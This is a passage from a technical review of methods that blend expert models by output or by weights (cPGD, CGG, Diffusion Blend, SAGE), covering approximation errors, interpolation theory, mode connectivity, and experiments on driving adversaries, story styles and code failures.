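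In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained one copy of a pretrained image model on images people preferred and another on images they rejected. Their method, cPGD, multiplies the difference between the two copies' predictions by a factor γ and adds the result to the pretrained model's prediction. Each copy learns to produce its own set of images, so training needs no preference pairs. They argue that a large γ can amplify a small difference, so training can stop before the copies overfit. They trained each copy for only 500 steps.

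CGG lets users choose all three models separately from existing ones, provided they represent images and noise in the same way. It can also apply several pairs at once. Choosing models separately is useful when a model with an unwanted trait is easier to find than one that reliably avoids it. For example, Lu and colleagues used a public model of the Studio Ghibli animation style as an anti-expert to keep that style out of images. They tested this on prompts that explicitly asked for the style and compared it with a negative prompt, which is a text instruction listing what to avoid. When both methods removed the same amount of the style, the negative prompt tended to turn illustrations into photographs, while subtracting the model kept them as illustrations.

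| Method | Anchor | Favoured | Unfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Pretrained model | Non-toxic expert | Toxic anti-expert |
| Multi-objective decoding, two experts | First expert | Second expert | First expert |
| Diffusion Blend, two experts | First expert | Second expert | First expert |
| cPGD | Pretrained model | Model of preferred images | Model of rejected images |
| CGG, removing a style | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Model of the style |

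In the two rows with a pair of experts, a user may want either expert, as with SAGE's realistic and aggressive experts. The methods in the other rows use the unfavoured model only as something to move away from.

### Why the diffusion version is approximate

To sample from p*, a diffusion model needs the right direction at every noise level. Finding it requires combining the clean distributions first and then adding noise to the result. But each expert only supplies directions for its own distribution with noise already added, so the software combines noisy distributions instead. Lu and colleagues explain that the order matters because adding noise blurs a distribution, and blurring a product of distributions gives a different result from multiplying blurred ones.

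A case with bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on zero shows the size of the error. Let each "image" be a single number, and let the variances be 1 for the anchor, 2 for the favoured model and 1 for the unfavoured one. Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), and raising a curve to a power multiplies its precision by that power. The precision of p* is therefore

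$$1 + \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 1\right) = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

Adding noise with a variance of 1 should raise the variance of p* by 1. Combining the noisy curves gives a different answer.

| γ | Variance of p* | Correct variance after adding noise | Variance from combining noisy curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 21 | 5.45 |
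| 2 | None | None | 6 |

At γ = 0 and γ = 1 the result is one of the original models, so there is no error. The error is 3% at γ = 0.5 but 20% at γ = 1.5.

At γ = 2 the precision of p* is zero, so the curve is flat out to infinity and no value of Z can make it a probability distribution. Above γ = 2, values further from zero get more weight. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that Z is finite. The limit on γ depends on the models. If the favoured model had a variance of 0.5 instead, the precision would be 1 + γ, and increasing γ would only make the outputs more alike. The limit doesn't apply to a language model, because it chooses from a finite list of tokens with positive probabilities, which can always be rescaled to sum to 1.

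When γ is too high, the sampler still returns an image without any warning, even though the distribution p* it is meant to sample from doesn't exist. In the example, combining the noisy curves gives a valid distribution as long as γ is less than 2 plus the variance of the noise. With γ = 2.5, the early, noisy steps therefore look normal, and the formula breaks down only near the end, when the variance falls to 0.5.

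Cheng and colleagues describe the approximation in terms of rewards. A noisy image could still become many different clean images, and the correct direction depends on the average of exp(reward/β) over them. Diffusion Blend's derivation replaces this with the average reward, which is easy to mix. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the error, which shrinks towards the end of generation, when the noisy image largely determines the final reward, and grows when β is very small. Extra correction steps can reduce the mismatch, but Lu and colleagues left them out of CGG.

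### Averaging finished paths

In driving, the simplest form of output blending is to let each expert complete a path and then average the two, point by point. Nie and colleagues tested this as an alternative to SAGE's weight blending, using the path

$$\tau(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{adv}}$$

This averages positions on the road rather than probabilities, so it can produce a path that neither expert would. If one expert passes a stopped lorry on the left and the other on the right, the average path may run into it. A geometric blend of probabilities would keep that path unlikely, because both experts assign it a low probability.

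Nie and colleagues also tried a method closer to multi-objective decoding. DenseTNT scores destinations before it works out paths, so destinations can take the place of tokens. The software combines the two experts' scores for each destination and picks the one with the highest combined score. The pretrained model then draws the path to it, so anything the experts learned about how to drive there is lost. Both alternatives gave a worse trade-off than weight blending in SAGE, whereas Shi and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found output blending better for text and images.

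### What it costs to run every expert

Weight blending averages the experts' weights once each time the user changes λ. After that, the blended model runs as fast as a single expert. Output blending normally runs every expert at every step, and it requires all of them to be in memory.

Lu and colleagues measured the time and memory CGG uses on the image model SDXL. Their combination of five pairs needs eight network runs per step instead of the eleven that separate models would require, because three pairs reuse the anchor. It took 24.93 seconds per image, compared with 3.18 for the pretrained model, and memory use rose from 11.5 to 45.7 gigabytes. *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* similarly criticises an earlier method because keeping a separate negative model substantially increases the resources needed for both training and generation.

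Several methods reduce the computation and memory that blending requires. Experts can be smaller than the model they steer. In the toxicity experiment, using the smallest GPT-2 for the expert and anti-expert worked about as well as using the large one, though the text was less fluent. Experts that are low-rank corrections to one set of weights can share most of their memory. Jiang and colleagues removed the extra runs by training a single model to imitate the output of cPGD, but a model trained to imitate one value of γ no longer lets the user adjust γ at test time.

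Cheng and colleagues found an approximation that needs less computation and still lets the user adjust the blend with λ. At each step, the software picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's direction. With λ = 0.3, it uses the second expert for about 30% of the steps. Each step changes the image only slightly, so the directions average out over many steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, this gives the same distribution as averaging the directions at every step.

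Generating an image took 5.46 seconds with the pretrained model, 11.11 seconds with the full blend of two experts and 5.64 seconds with random selection. The pretrained model scored −0.22 for matching the prompt and −0.14 for appearance. With the two preferences weighted equally, the full blend scored 0.27 and 0.21, and random selection scored 0.31 and 0.14. Random selection therefore kept most of the full blend's improvement in about half the time, but shifted the balance towards matching the prompt.

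In a language model, the same method would give the ordinary average of the experts' probabilities instead of the geometric one. Picking A or B at random for each token in the earlier example would give the first three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Random selection also cannot extrapolate, even in a diffusion model, because λ = 1.5 would require picking the first expert with a probability of −0.5.

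## What the mathematics shows about blended weights

Unlike a geometric blend of outputs, blended weights have no exact formula linking them to the mixed reward. Nie and colleagues therefore make assumptions about the shape of the rewards and work out how close a weight blend comes to the best possible model for a given user.

Their theory treats each reward as a function of the weights θ. R_adv(θ) is the average adversarial reward of the paths that a network with weights θ generates, and R_real(θ) is the average of −P_real. The theory omits the map condition and the final choice among candidate paths, so it covers only the blended network's performance on two goals.

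### Two round hills

In the simplest version, each reward is a round hill over the space of weights, and both hills are equally steep:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = C_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\theta - a\|^2 \qquad R_{\text{real}}(\theta) = C_{\text{real}} - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\theta - r\|^2$$

The peaks are at the weights a and r, and η is the curvature. Nie and colleagues adapted this model from Rame and colleagues, who used it for experts that were each trained on one reward.

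A user who puts weight μ on danger wants to maximise μR_adv + (1−μ)R_real. The slope of this sum is zero at

$$\hat\theta_\mu = \mu\,a + (1-\mu)\,r$$

so the best weights for any user lie on the straight line between the two peaks.

The experts lie on the same line. Each one trains with weight β on its own goal and 1−β on the other. (This β is 0.9 in SAGE and is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.) The aggressive expert ends up at θ₁ = βa + (1−β)r and the realistic one at θ₀ = (1−β)a + βr. In a blend of the two, the share of a is

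$$(1-\lambda)(1-\beta) + \lambda\beta = 1 - \beta + \lambda(2\beta - 1)$$

Setting this share equal to μ gives the right position for the dial:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu + \beta - 1}{2\beta - 1}$$

This λ lies between 0 and 1 exactly when μ lies between 1−β and β. For every user in that range, interpolation finds the best possible weights. With β = 0.9, the formula gives these settings:

| User's weight on danger, μ | Mixing coefficient needed, λ |
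|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.125 |

Setting λ equal to μ would be slightly wrong. For example, λ = 0.3 gives the user the best model for μ = 0.34.

A user who cares only about danger needs λ = 1.125, slightly beyond the aggressive expert. This extrapolation cancels the effect of realism, which made up a tenth of that expert's training reward. Past this peak, the adversarial reward falls back to its λ = 1 value at λ = 1.25, and at λ = 1.5 it is no higher than at λ = 0.75, while realism keeps getting worse.

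If the user sticks to interpolation, the loss is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\mu - \mu_{\text{clip}}\right)^2\|a - r\|^2$$

where μ_clip is μ moved to the nearest value between 1−β and β. For μ = 1 and β = 0.9, this is 1% of the adversarial reward that would be lost by moving all the way from a to r.

Under Nie and colleagues' formula, a β closer to 1 covers a wider range of preferences optimally, although they write that a β closer to 0.5 does. The range runs from 1−β to β, so its width is 2β−1, which is 0.8 for β = 0.9 and 0.2 for β = 0.6. At β = 1 it covers every user, so in this model, training each expert partly on the other's goal brings no benefit.

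### Hills that are steeper in some directions

If one reward curves more sharply than the other by the same factor in every direction, the best weights for each user are still on the line between the two peaks, but closer to the peak of the sharper reward. For example, if the adversarial reward curves four times as sharply as the realism reward, the best weights for an even preference lie 80% of the way towards a. With β = 0.9, reaching them takes λ = 0.74 instead of 0.5. Interpolation is still exact for the same range of users, but the λ values they need change. Nobody knows the curvatures of a real network in advance, so it makes sense to choose λ by trying several values on held-out examples, as Rame and colleagues suggest.

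The result breaks down when the steepness depends on the direction. Take a model with two weights, x and y. The adversarial reward peaks at (1, 1), with curvature 1 along x and 4 along y. The realism reward peaks at (0, 0), with curvature 4 along x and 1 along y:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-1)^2 + 4(y-1)^2\right] \qquad R_{\text{real}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[4x^2 + y^2\right]$$

For an even preference, the best point is (0.2, 0.8), because realism is more sensitive to x and danger is more sensitive to y. This point scores −0.4. Blending the two pure experts only gives points on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where x and y are equal, so it can't reach (0.2, 0.8). The best blend over all values of λ is (0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.625.

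Rame and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of loss for quadratic rewards whose curvatures differ along each weight. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any one weight. If each reward falls by the same amount Δ between its own peak and the other's, the best blend loses at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta$$

In the example, M = 4 and Δ = 2.5, so the limit for an even preference is 0.225. This equals the difference between −0.4 and −0.625, so the example is a worst case. When M = 1, the limit is zero and the blend is exact. Rame and colleagues expect M to grow as the rewards become more different, and they acknowledge that blending is likely to do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic, which is a particular concern for opposed experts.

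The small share of the other goal helps here. With β = 0.9, the aggressive expert in the example moves from (1, 1) to about (0.69, 0.97), and the realistic one from (0, 0) to about (0.03, 0.31). Both move towards the curve that the best weights follow as μ changes, and the line between them passes much closer to (0.2, 0.8).

| Experts | Best interpolated score, even preference | Best interpolated score, danger only |
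|---|---|---|
| Pure (β = 1) | −0.625 | 0 |
| β = 0.9 | −0.464 | −0.049 |
| β = 0.6 | −0.400 | −0.305 |
| Best possible model | −0.400 | 0 |

Giving a tenth of the reward to the other goal removes about 70% of the loss in the middle and adds little loss at the ends. At β = 0.6, the middle is almost perfect, but a user who wants only danger gets a poor result. Extrapolation helps this user less than it did with round hills. With β = 0.9, the best setting is still λ = 1.125, but it improves the score only from −0.049 to −0.032 because the line now misses the adversarial peak.

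Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, make the same case for training language models on mixed rewards. In their example, the optimum for equal preferences is (2, −0.6). The midpoint of two pure experts is (2, 0), while the midpoint of two experts trained on 60/40 mixtures is about (2, −0.58). This comparison overstates the benefit of mixed training a little because it fixes λ at 0.5. On their rewards, the optimum scores −2.6 and the pure experts' midpoint scores −3.5. A better λ would raise the pure experts' score to about −2.86, which closes most of the gap, so mixed training is needed only for the rest.

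Xie and colleagues also warn against a small β, because experts trained on nearly the same mixture differ so little that blending them gives poor control. They restrict β to values between 0.5 and 1 and choose among a few candidates with short training runs.

These examples use made-up hills, but Shi and colleagues proved that the problem can arise with the training objective itself. When training maximises a reward minus a Kullback–Leibler penalty for drift, there are networks and rewards for which no blend is the best model for a mixed preference. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are or how far a blend typically falls short of the best model.

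### A bound for other shapes

Theorem 1, the main theoretical result in SAGE, also covers rewards that aren't quadratic, as long as they meet two conditions on how they curve. The slope of a reward may change by at most L per unit of distance (L-smoothness), and the reward must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a round hill of curvature m (strong concavity). For the round hills, L and m both equal η.

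Let d be the distance between the two experts' weights. The theorem states that the best interpolated blend loses at most

$$\frac{\max\left(c_1^2 L_1^2,\; c_0^2 L_0^2\right)}{2m_\mu}\,d^2, \qquad c_1 = \frac{\mu+\beta-1}{2\beta-1}, \quad c_0 = \frac{\beta-\mu}{2\beta-1}$$

L₁ and L₀ are the smoothness constants of the aggressive and realistic experts' training rewards, and m_μ is the user's weighted average of the two m's. The paper's appendix uses μ as the weight on realism at this point, but these formulas keep it as the weight on danger. The coefficient c₁ has the same formula as λ in the round-hill model.

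The proof starts from a standard fact about strongly concave functions: a point where the slope has size g is at most g²/2m below the peak. It is therefore enough to limit the slope of the user's reward at the blend. That slope equals c₁ times the slope of the aggressive expert's reward plus c₀ times the slope of the realistic expert's. Each expert sits at the peak of its own reward, where the slope is zero, so at the blend the slope of that reward is at most L times the distance to the expert. The blend is (1−λ)d from the aggressive expert and λd from the realistic one. Adding the two parts gives a limit on the slope of

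$$\left(|c_1|L_1(1-\lambda) + |c_0|L_0\lambda\right)d$$

Nie and colleagues then take the largest value that this expression reaches for any λ between 0 and 1, and square it.

That last step greatly weakens the theorem, because a bound for the worst λ holds for every λ, including 0 and 1, where there is no blending. In the round-hill model with an even preference, the bound is ηd²/8, which is exactly what the user would lose by taking either expert unblended. With the blend at λ = 0.5, the user loses nothing. Taking the smallest value over λ would also be valid and would give a tighter bound, but the expression changes linearly with λ, so its smallest value is at one of the ends too. Theorem 1 therefore shows that no model on the line can be very bad if the experts are close together and the constants are moderate, but it can't show that blending is better than picking an expert.

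Nie and colleagues argue that d should be small because both experts start from the same pretrained model. Lowering β would also bring the experts closer together, but it increases c₁ and c₀, which both have 2β−1 in the denominator. For the round hills and a user who wants only danger, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.6 makes d² 16 times smaller but raises c₁² from 1.27 to 9, so the bound falls by only a little more than half. The actual loss becomes 16 times larger, because the aggressive expert has moved away from the adversarial peak. In a real network, random differences between training runs might also keep the experts apart. If d only halved as a result, the bound would be 78% looser.

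The assumptions are also hard to meet. Nie and colleagues say their rewards are built from smooth operations, but the adversarial reward jumps when a near miss turns into a collision. Averaging over many paths softens the jump. Strong concavity is harder to defend, and even the toy model from the first section, which multiplies two weights to get a speed, violates it. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the speed unchanged, so the reward has a direction at its peak with no curvature, which makes m zero and the bound infinite. Nie and colleagues respond that the assumption only has to hold near a good solution, and that weight decay, a training technique that pulls weights towards zero, adds some curvature. If it adds only a little, m is small and the bound is large. They don't estimate L or m, so there is no figure for how much SAGE's own blends could lose.

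They conclude that linear interpolation is "not merely a heuristic but a principled method". That is fair for the round hills, but for a real network, Tsoi and Dönmez seem closer to right in calling blending a heuristic whose accuracy has to be measured.

### Averaging weights or averaging paths

Proposition 1 in SAGE compares weight blending with averaging the experts' finished paths. It scores a path by half its squared distance from an ideal path, so a lower loss is better. The difference between the two expected losses is approximately

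$$L_{\text{weights}} - L_{\text{paths}} \approx \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\tau\|^2 - \frac{d^2L_{\text{weights}}}{d\lambda^2}\right)$$

Δτ is the difference between the two experts' paths. When it is large, averaging the paths works well because the experts' errors partly cancel. The other term is the curvature of the weight blend's loss along the line between the experts' weights. Blending the weights works better than averaging the paths when this curvature is larger than the squared difference between the paths.

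Nie and colleagues argue that the curvature term dominates in fine-tuned models, citing measured reward curves that bulge upwards between the experts. An upward bulge in reward corresponds to a loss that curves upwards, but this curvature favours weight blending only if it exceeds the squared difference. If a network's path changed at a constant rate as λ increased, the loss would curve upwards by exactly the squared difference, and averaging weights would give the same result as averaging paths.

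The toy model shows how little the curvature alone settles. At λ = 0.5 the weight blend cuts in at 2.40 metres per second, and the average of the experts' speeds is 2.32. Treating speed as the output and choosing two different ideal speeds gives:

| Ideal speed | Loss, weights averaged | Loss, speeds averaged | Curvature of the loss | Squared difference between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0162 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
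| 2.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0072 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The loss has strong upward curvature in both rows, but weight blending does better only in the first. Both rows use the same experts and the same line between them, and differ only in whether the ideal lies above or below the two blends.

Nie and colleagues restate the condition for a loss shaped like a round bowl. In that case, weight blending performs better if the bowl's curvature exceeds the sensitivity of the network's outputs to weight changes along the line joining the experts. They consider this "readily satisfied" after fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models should be fairly insensitive in that direction, but they report no measurement of either quantity.

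The derivation assumes that the Hessian of the network's output, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, stays nearly constant between the experts. It also drops a squared term and replaces the output's rate of change with the difference between the two experts' outputs. These approximations cause small errors in the toy example, where the formula predicts differences of −0.008 and +0.016 and the true differences are −0.011 and +0.013.

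Using squared error to stand in for preference is a bigger assumption. SAGE never trains towards a single ideal path, and when a scene has several good paths, distance from just one of them is a poor measure of quality. The proposition also covers only path averaging, although Nie and colleagues treat their test against a blend of destination scores as further support for it.

Shi and colleagues note that if two language models differ only in their last layer, and that layer is linear, averaging their weights is exactly the same as averaging their logits. Rame and colleagues use an expansion like the one behind Proposition 1 to argue that weight blending and output blending give similar results whenever the weights are close. In their image-captioning test, averaging the predictions scored better than averaging the weights.

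### Measurements along the line

The theory depends on how the weights between the two experts behave. Nie and colleagues found that the angle between the two preference vectors was between 0° and 90°, so fine-tuning moved both experts partly in a common direction. As λ changed, the length of the blend's preference vector and its angle to the aggressive vector changed smoothly, but this would be true along a straight line between almost any two vectors, including those of two networks that don't blend at all.

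The reward measurements are more informative. Nie and colleagues found a ridge of high reward joining the two experts on a flat slice through weight space that contains both. They also plotted reward against λ and compared it with the straight line between the experts' own rewards. They describe the blends as closely tracking or even exceeding that line in the main text, but as strictly above it in the appendix. Either way, reward does not collapse between the experts, though averaging weights could easily have caused that.

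This is close to the definition of linear mode connectivity that Rame and colleagues use. They require that, for every reward and every λ between 0 and 1, the blend scores at least as well as the corresponding average of the experts' scores:

$$R_k\big((1-\lambda)\theta_0 + \lambda\theta_1\big) \;\geq\; (1-\lambda)R_k(\theta_0) + \lambda R_k(\theta_1)$$

The definition compares a blend with the experts, not with the best model that training could find. The example with peaks at (0, 0) and (1, 1) meets this definition easily. At the midpoint, both rewards are −0.625, while the average of the pure experts' scores is −1.25. But the midpoint still scores well below (0.2, 0.8), which is off the line. Rame and colleagues therefore treat connectivity and Pareto optimality as separate hypotheses. A reward curve along the line can support connectivity but can't show whether a better model exists elsewhere,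 and a flat slice through a very high-dimensional space shows little more.

### When the straight line fails

Connectivity is not guaranteed in general. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a class of multi-layer networks, the error on the straight line between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large. In the toy model, for example, the weights (1, 2) and (100, 0.02) both give a speed of 2, but their average, (50.5, 1.01), gives a speed of about 51.

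Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in the attention layers of language models, which multiply two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. But if only one of the two experts has the reversed signs, averaging their weights gives zero and the layer stops working. A shared starting point doesn't rule this out in principle. In practice, training moves in small steps and reaches only some of the possible solutions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* gives this as one reason such failures are rarer than the proof might suggest.

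*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tested how much of their starting weights two networks must share to be connected. It reset parts of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to random values before further training. The networks generally stayed connected when only the first layer or all the attention layers were reset. When the whole network was reset, they were connected only on small datasets, and an extensive search for a better alignment of their parts didn't help on large ones. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise concludes that a straight connection typically needs either shared early training or a rearrangement of one network's units to match the other's. SAGE's experts share all of their pretraining, which is the favourable case in these results.

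Shared pretraining isn't always enough for averaging to work, though. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Some pairs of models had large barriers of high loss between them. On each task the models fell into clusters, connected only within a cluster, and the clusters matched different strategies for handling unfamiliar examples. So models with similar training can learn different ways of solving a task, and averaging their weights may then produce a model that solves it badly.

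*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports barriers after fine-tuning in two conditions: when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was large, and when an easy cue in the training data always predicted the right answer. In both, the fine-tuned model responded to the cue differently from the pretrained one, and a curved path could join the two models but a straight one couldn't. SAGE uses a small learning rate of 0.00001, which should help. But opposed rewards could push the experts towards different features of a scene, and longer training gives them more time to diverge. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training in two experiments, on news summaries and image captions, and blending still worked well.

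Connectivity can also hold for one goal and fail for another. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) merged checkpoints from an image model that had gained some abilities and lost others during training. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, the merged models scored 0.7 to 1.7 points above the weighted average of their parents' scores. On ReasonSeg, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a text refers to, every merged model scored slightly below that average. Both results come from the same merged weights, so the reward curve for realism can't be inferred from the curve for danger.

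Even where the weights connect well, changing λ may not change the output predictably. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *Bone Soups*, argues that the path from a network's weights to its final text is too long and complex for precise control. Its method keeps the weight blend as a base model and adds a second model, also a blend, that adjusts the base model's logits as it generates text.

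## Experiments that turn the dial between the experts

Three studies varied λ between 0 and 1 and measured the effect on traffic collisions, the style of stories and how computer programs fail.

### Collisions with four drivers

Nie and colleagues tested SAGE in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and counted an attack as successful if it led to a collision. They compared three settings of the user's preference, which controls both λ and the final choice among candidate paths. Each setting faced four drivers in turn:

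- a replayed car, which follows its recorded path and can't react
- the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard set of rules that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and changes lanes when needed
- a trained driver, which learned by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic and had never met an adversary
- a rule-based expert, which knows the exact position of every car, predicts collisions and slows down to avoid them

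| Driver | Collisions at 0 | Collisions at 0.5 | Collisions at 1 | Share of the rise between 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed car | 16.26% | 50.41% | 76.15% | 57% |
| IDM | 13.90% | 20.98% | 33.51% | 36% |
| Trained driver | 11.20% | 13.66% | 28.42% | 14% |
| Rule-based expert | 4.89% | 11.14% | 19.84% | 42% |

Collisions increase with the setting for every driver, but by very different amounts. For the trained driver, they barely rise in the first half of the range. Its percentages correspond to 41, 50 and 104 collisions in 366 scenes, and chance could easily produce a difference of nine between two independent runs of that size. Using the same scenes for both settings may make the comparison more precise, but the paper gives no error ranges. A tester who moves the dial from 0 to 0.5 for this driver can't count on harder scenes.

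The adversary behaves much the same against all four drivers, with a behaviour penalty of about 0.33 at the lowest setting, 0.48 to 0.50 in the middle and 1.43 to 1.47 at the top. The collision rates therefore differ mostly because of how the drivers respond. SAGE aims the adversary at the path the driver took through the unmodified scene, and a driver that brakes or swerves may no longer be on it. At the most aggressive setting, the adversary hits the rule-based expert only slightly more often than it hits the replayed car at the mildest setting.

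The penalty also rises unevenly. Against the replayed car, it goes from 0.332 to 0.483 and then to 1.429, so 86% of the increase comes in the second half of the range. The rule for choosing among candidate paths could explain much of this. It weights danger by μ and realism by 1 − μ, so one point of danger is worth one point of realism at μ = 0.5, three at μ = 0.75 and nine at μ = 0.9. At μ = 1, realism has no weight. Equal steps in the user's preference therefore change this trade-off by different amounts, even before the blended weights have any effect.

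Three settings are too few to show whether collisions increase smoothly, but Nie and colleagues also plotted a finer sweep. In it, the collision rate rises steadily and the generated motion becomes less like recorded traffic. They measured this difference in motion with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one distribution's values must shift to match another's. In the three-setting results for the replayed car, the distance rises from 1.46 to 2.10 for acceleration and from 0.054 to 0.184 for turning. However, it falls from 9.31 to 8.09 for speed, so the more aggressive scenes are closer to the recordings in that respect.

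The figures for the replayed car are close to a training score, because the experts trained on these scenes and the aggressive one earned rewards for hitting cars on these same recorded paths. The other three drivers take different paths through the same scenes, so none of these tests measures how well the dial works in traffic scenes the experts have not seen.

A table caption describes SAGE as trained with separate adversarial weights, which could mean a separate model for each setting. But the scores in the table most likely come from blends, because the text presents them as evidence of control at test time, and the models that Nie and colleagues did train separately have different scores.

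### Style in generated stories

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis tested their style experts on 1,000 story openings. Each blended version of Llama 2 continued every opening three times. For each style, they trained a classifier on examples held back from the experts' training. The politeness classifier, for instance, estimates the probability that each continuation is polite, and the average probability is the blend's politeness score.

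All five scores rose smoothly as λ went from 0 to 1. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost in a straight line. Sentiment and humour changed little near either end and more in between. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found similar results with four other models with 8 to 14 billion weights.

The flat ends don't necessarily mean that the text stops changing there. A classifier of this kind computes a raw score and passes it through the logistic function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose the raw score rises in equal steps as λ increases:

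| λ | Raw score, narrow range | Probability | Raw score, wide range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.998 |

The raw score changes at a constant rate in both ranges, but the narrow range gives nearly a straight line and the wide range gives flat ends. If the classifier separates positive from negative text very easily, it could produce flat ends by itself. Human ratings of how positive the stories are would help to distinguish changes in the text from the shape of the classifier's scale.

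The scores are also averages, and a single story can differ a great deal from the average. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis print a story in which the reader enters a rip in time. With sentiment set to its most positive, it begins with the reader "10 years older and wondering how it happened", which is not especially cheerful. An average of 0.5 could come from stories that are all neutral or from an even mixture of happy and gloomy ones, so someone who wants one neutral story can't tell from the average how likely they are to get it.

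Blending the experts did not hurt text quality. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity averaged 4.95 for the blends and 5.04 for models trained directly on mixed data. The stories from both were also about equally varied in wording.

Asking for a style level in words worked much less well. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis told a chat version of Llama 2 to continue each story with, for example, a sentiment score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured scores rose only slightly as the requested scores increased.

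In a model that combined all five styles, increasing λ for one style raised its score, and the effect was stronger when that style had a larger share of the average. Most styles had little effect on one another, but in some pairs, changing one also changed the other. For instance, some blends became more humorous when the user had changed only another style. This may be partly because the weight changes of the humour experts overlapped more with those of other styles.

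Entanglement mattered little until the interfering style had a share of about 0.4 to 0.6. In an equal blend, each style has a share of 0.2 if there are five styles but 0.5 if there are two, so a user may find two entangled styles harder to control separately than five. Better training might remove some of the entanglement, but Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis point out that some may be inherent in language, since polite text might always be more formal.

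### Slow programs and wrong programs

Zheng and colleagues tested blends of their loose and strict code experts on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, 123 of them hard. They ran each program's tests in order of input size and stopped at the first failure, which they labelled either a resource-limit failure (out of time or memory) or a correctness failure (a crash or a wrong answer).

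As λ moved from the loose expert to the strict one, resource-limit failures steadily fell and correctness failures rose, while the share of programs that solved the problem barely changed. This pattern held for the 32-billion-parameter model whether it only reasoned, could run Python, or worked in a full computer terminal. It also held for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Zheng and colleagues compared models from the two ends of the dial, repeating some of the training runs with three random seeds. Models at one end were trained only on tests with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, and models at the other end on every test. On hard problems, training on every test cut resource-limit failures from 17.3% to 8.7% but raised correctness failures from 37.5% to 49.0%. Both changes are well beyond the variation between seeds, which had standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. A user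 who turns the dial towards efficiency gets fewer slow programs but should not expect more solved problems.

This result depends on the labels being right. A program that runs out of time may also contain a mistake that the test never reached. If many did, turning the dial might only be exposing wrong answers that had been there all along. To check this, Zheng and colleagues took programs from the trained models and reran every resource-limit failure with 100 times as much time. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, which confirmed that they were correct but slow. For programs that still ran out of time or memory, the researchers asked the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet several times whether the logic was right, took the majority answer and reviewed disagreements by hand.

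They reclassified between 5% and 32% of the resource-limit failures as wrong programs, depending on the training and the set-up. The trade-off remained, and the counts below, for the model that could run Python, show why.

| Training | Resource-limit failures | Share that hid wrong programs | Remaining slow programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests shorter than 100 characters | 140 | 5.0% | 133 |
| All tests | 89 | 22.5% | 69 |

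Hidden mistakes were more common under the strict training, so removing them increases the drop in slow programs from 36% to 48%. The check relies partly on a language model's judgement, but errors in that judgement would have to be large and lopsided to reverse the result.

Although the solve rate stays flat, the models solve different problems. The best single model in the sweep solved 66 of the hard problems at least once, while a pool of blends with λ between 0 and 1 solved 79. Some of the gain comes from extra attempts, because each model in the pool wrote its own set of programs. In another comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a pool and a single model the same number of attempts. The pool still did better, but it included models beyond the two experts.

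Zheng and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that controls the trade-off. The two experts' weights differ by similar amounts in nearly all of the 64 layers, but swapping only the middle 32 layers of one expert for those of the other shifted the failures about as much as swapping the whole model. Swapping just eight of those layers produced about half the shift. Changing λ therefore alters many weights that have little to do with this behaviour. Blending only the middle layers might have fewer side effects, but they did not test this.

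In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues blended an expert that was better at solving a problem on the first try with one trained with a reward for solving it at least once in eight tries. They tested the blends on 454 problems, with 200 programs per problem. First-try success and success within 100 tries changed smoothly between the experts, but the gap between them was largest for blends in the middle. Testing only the two experts would have missed this peak.

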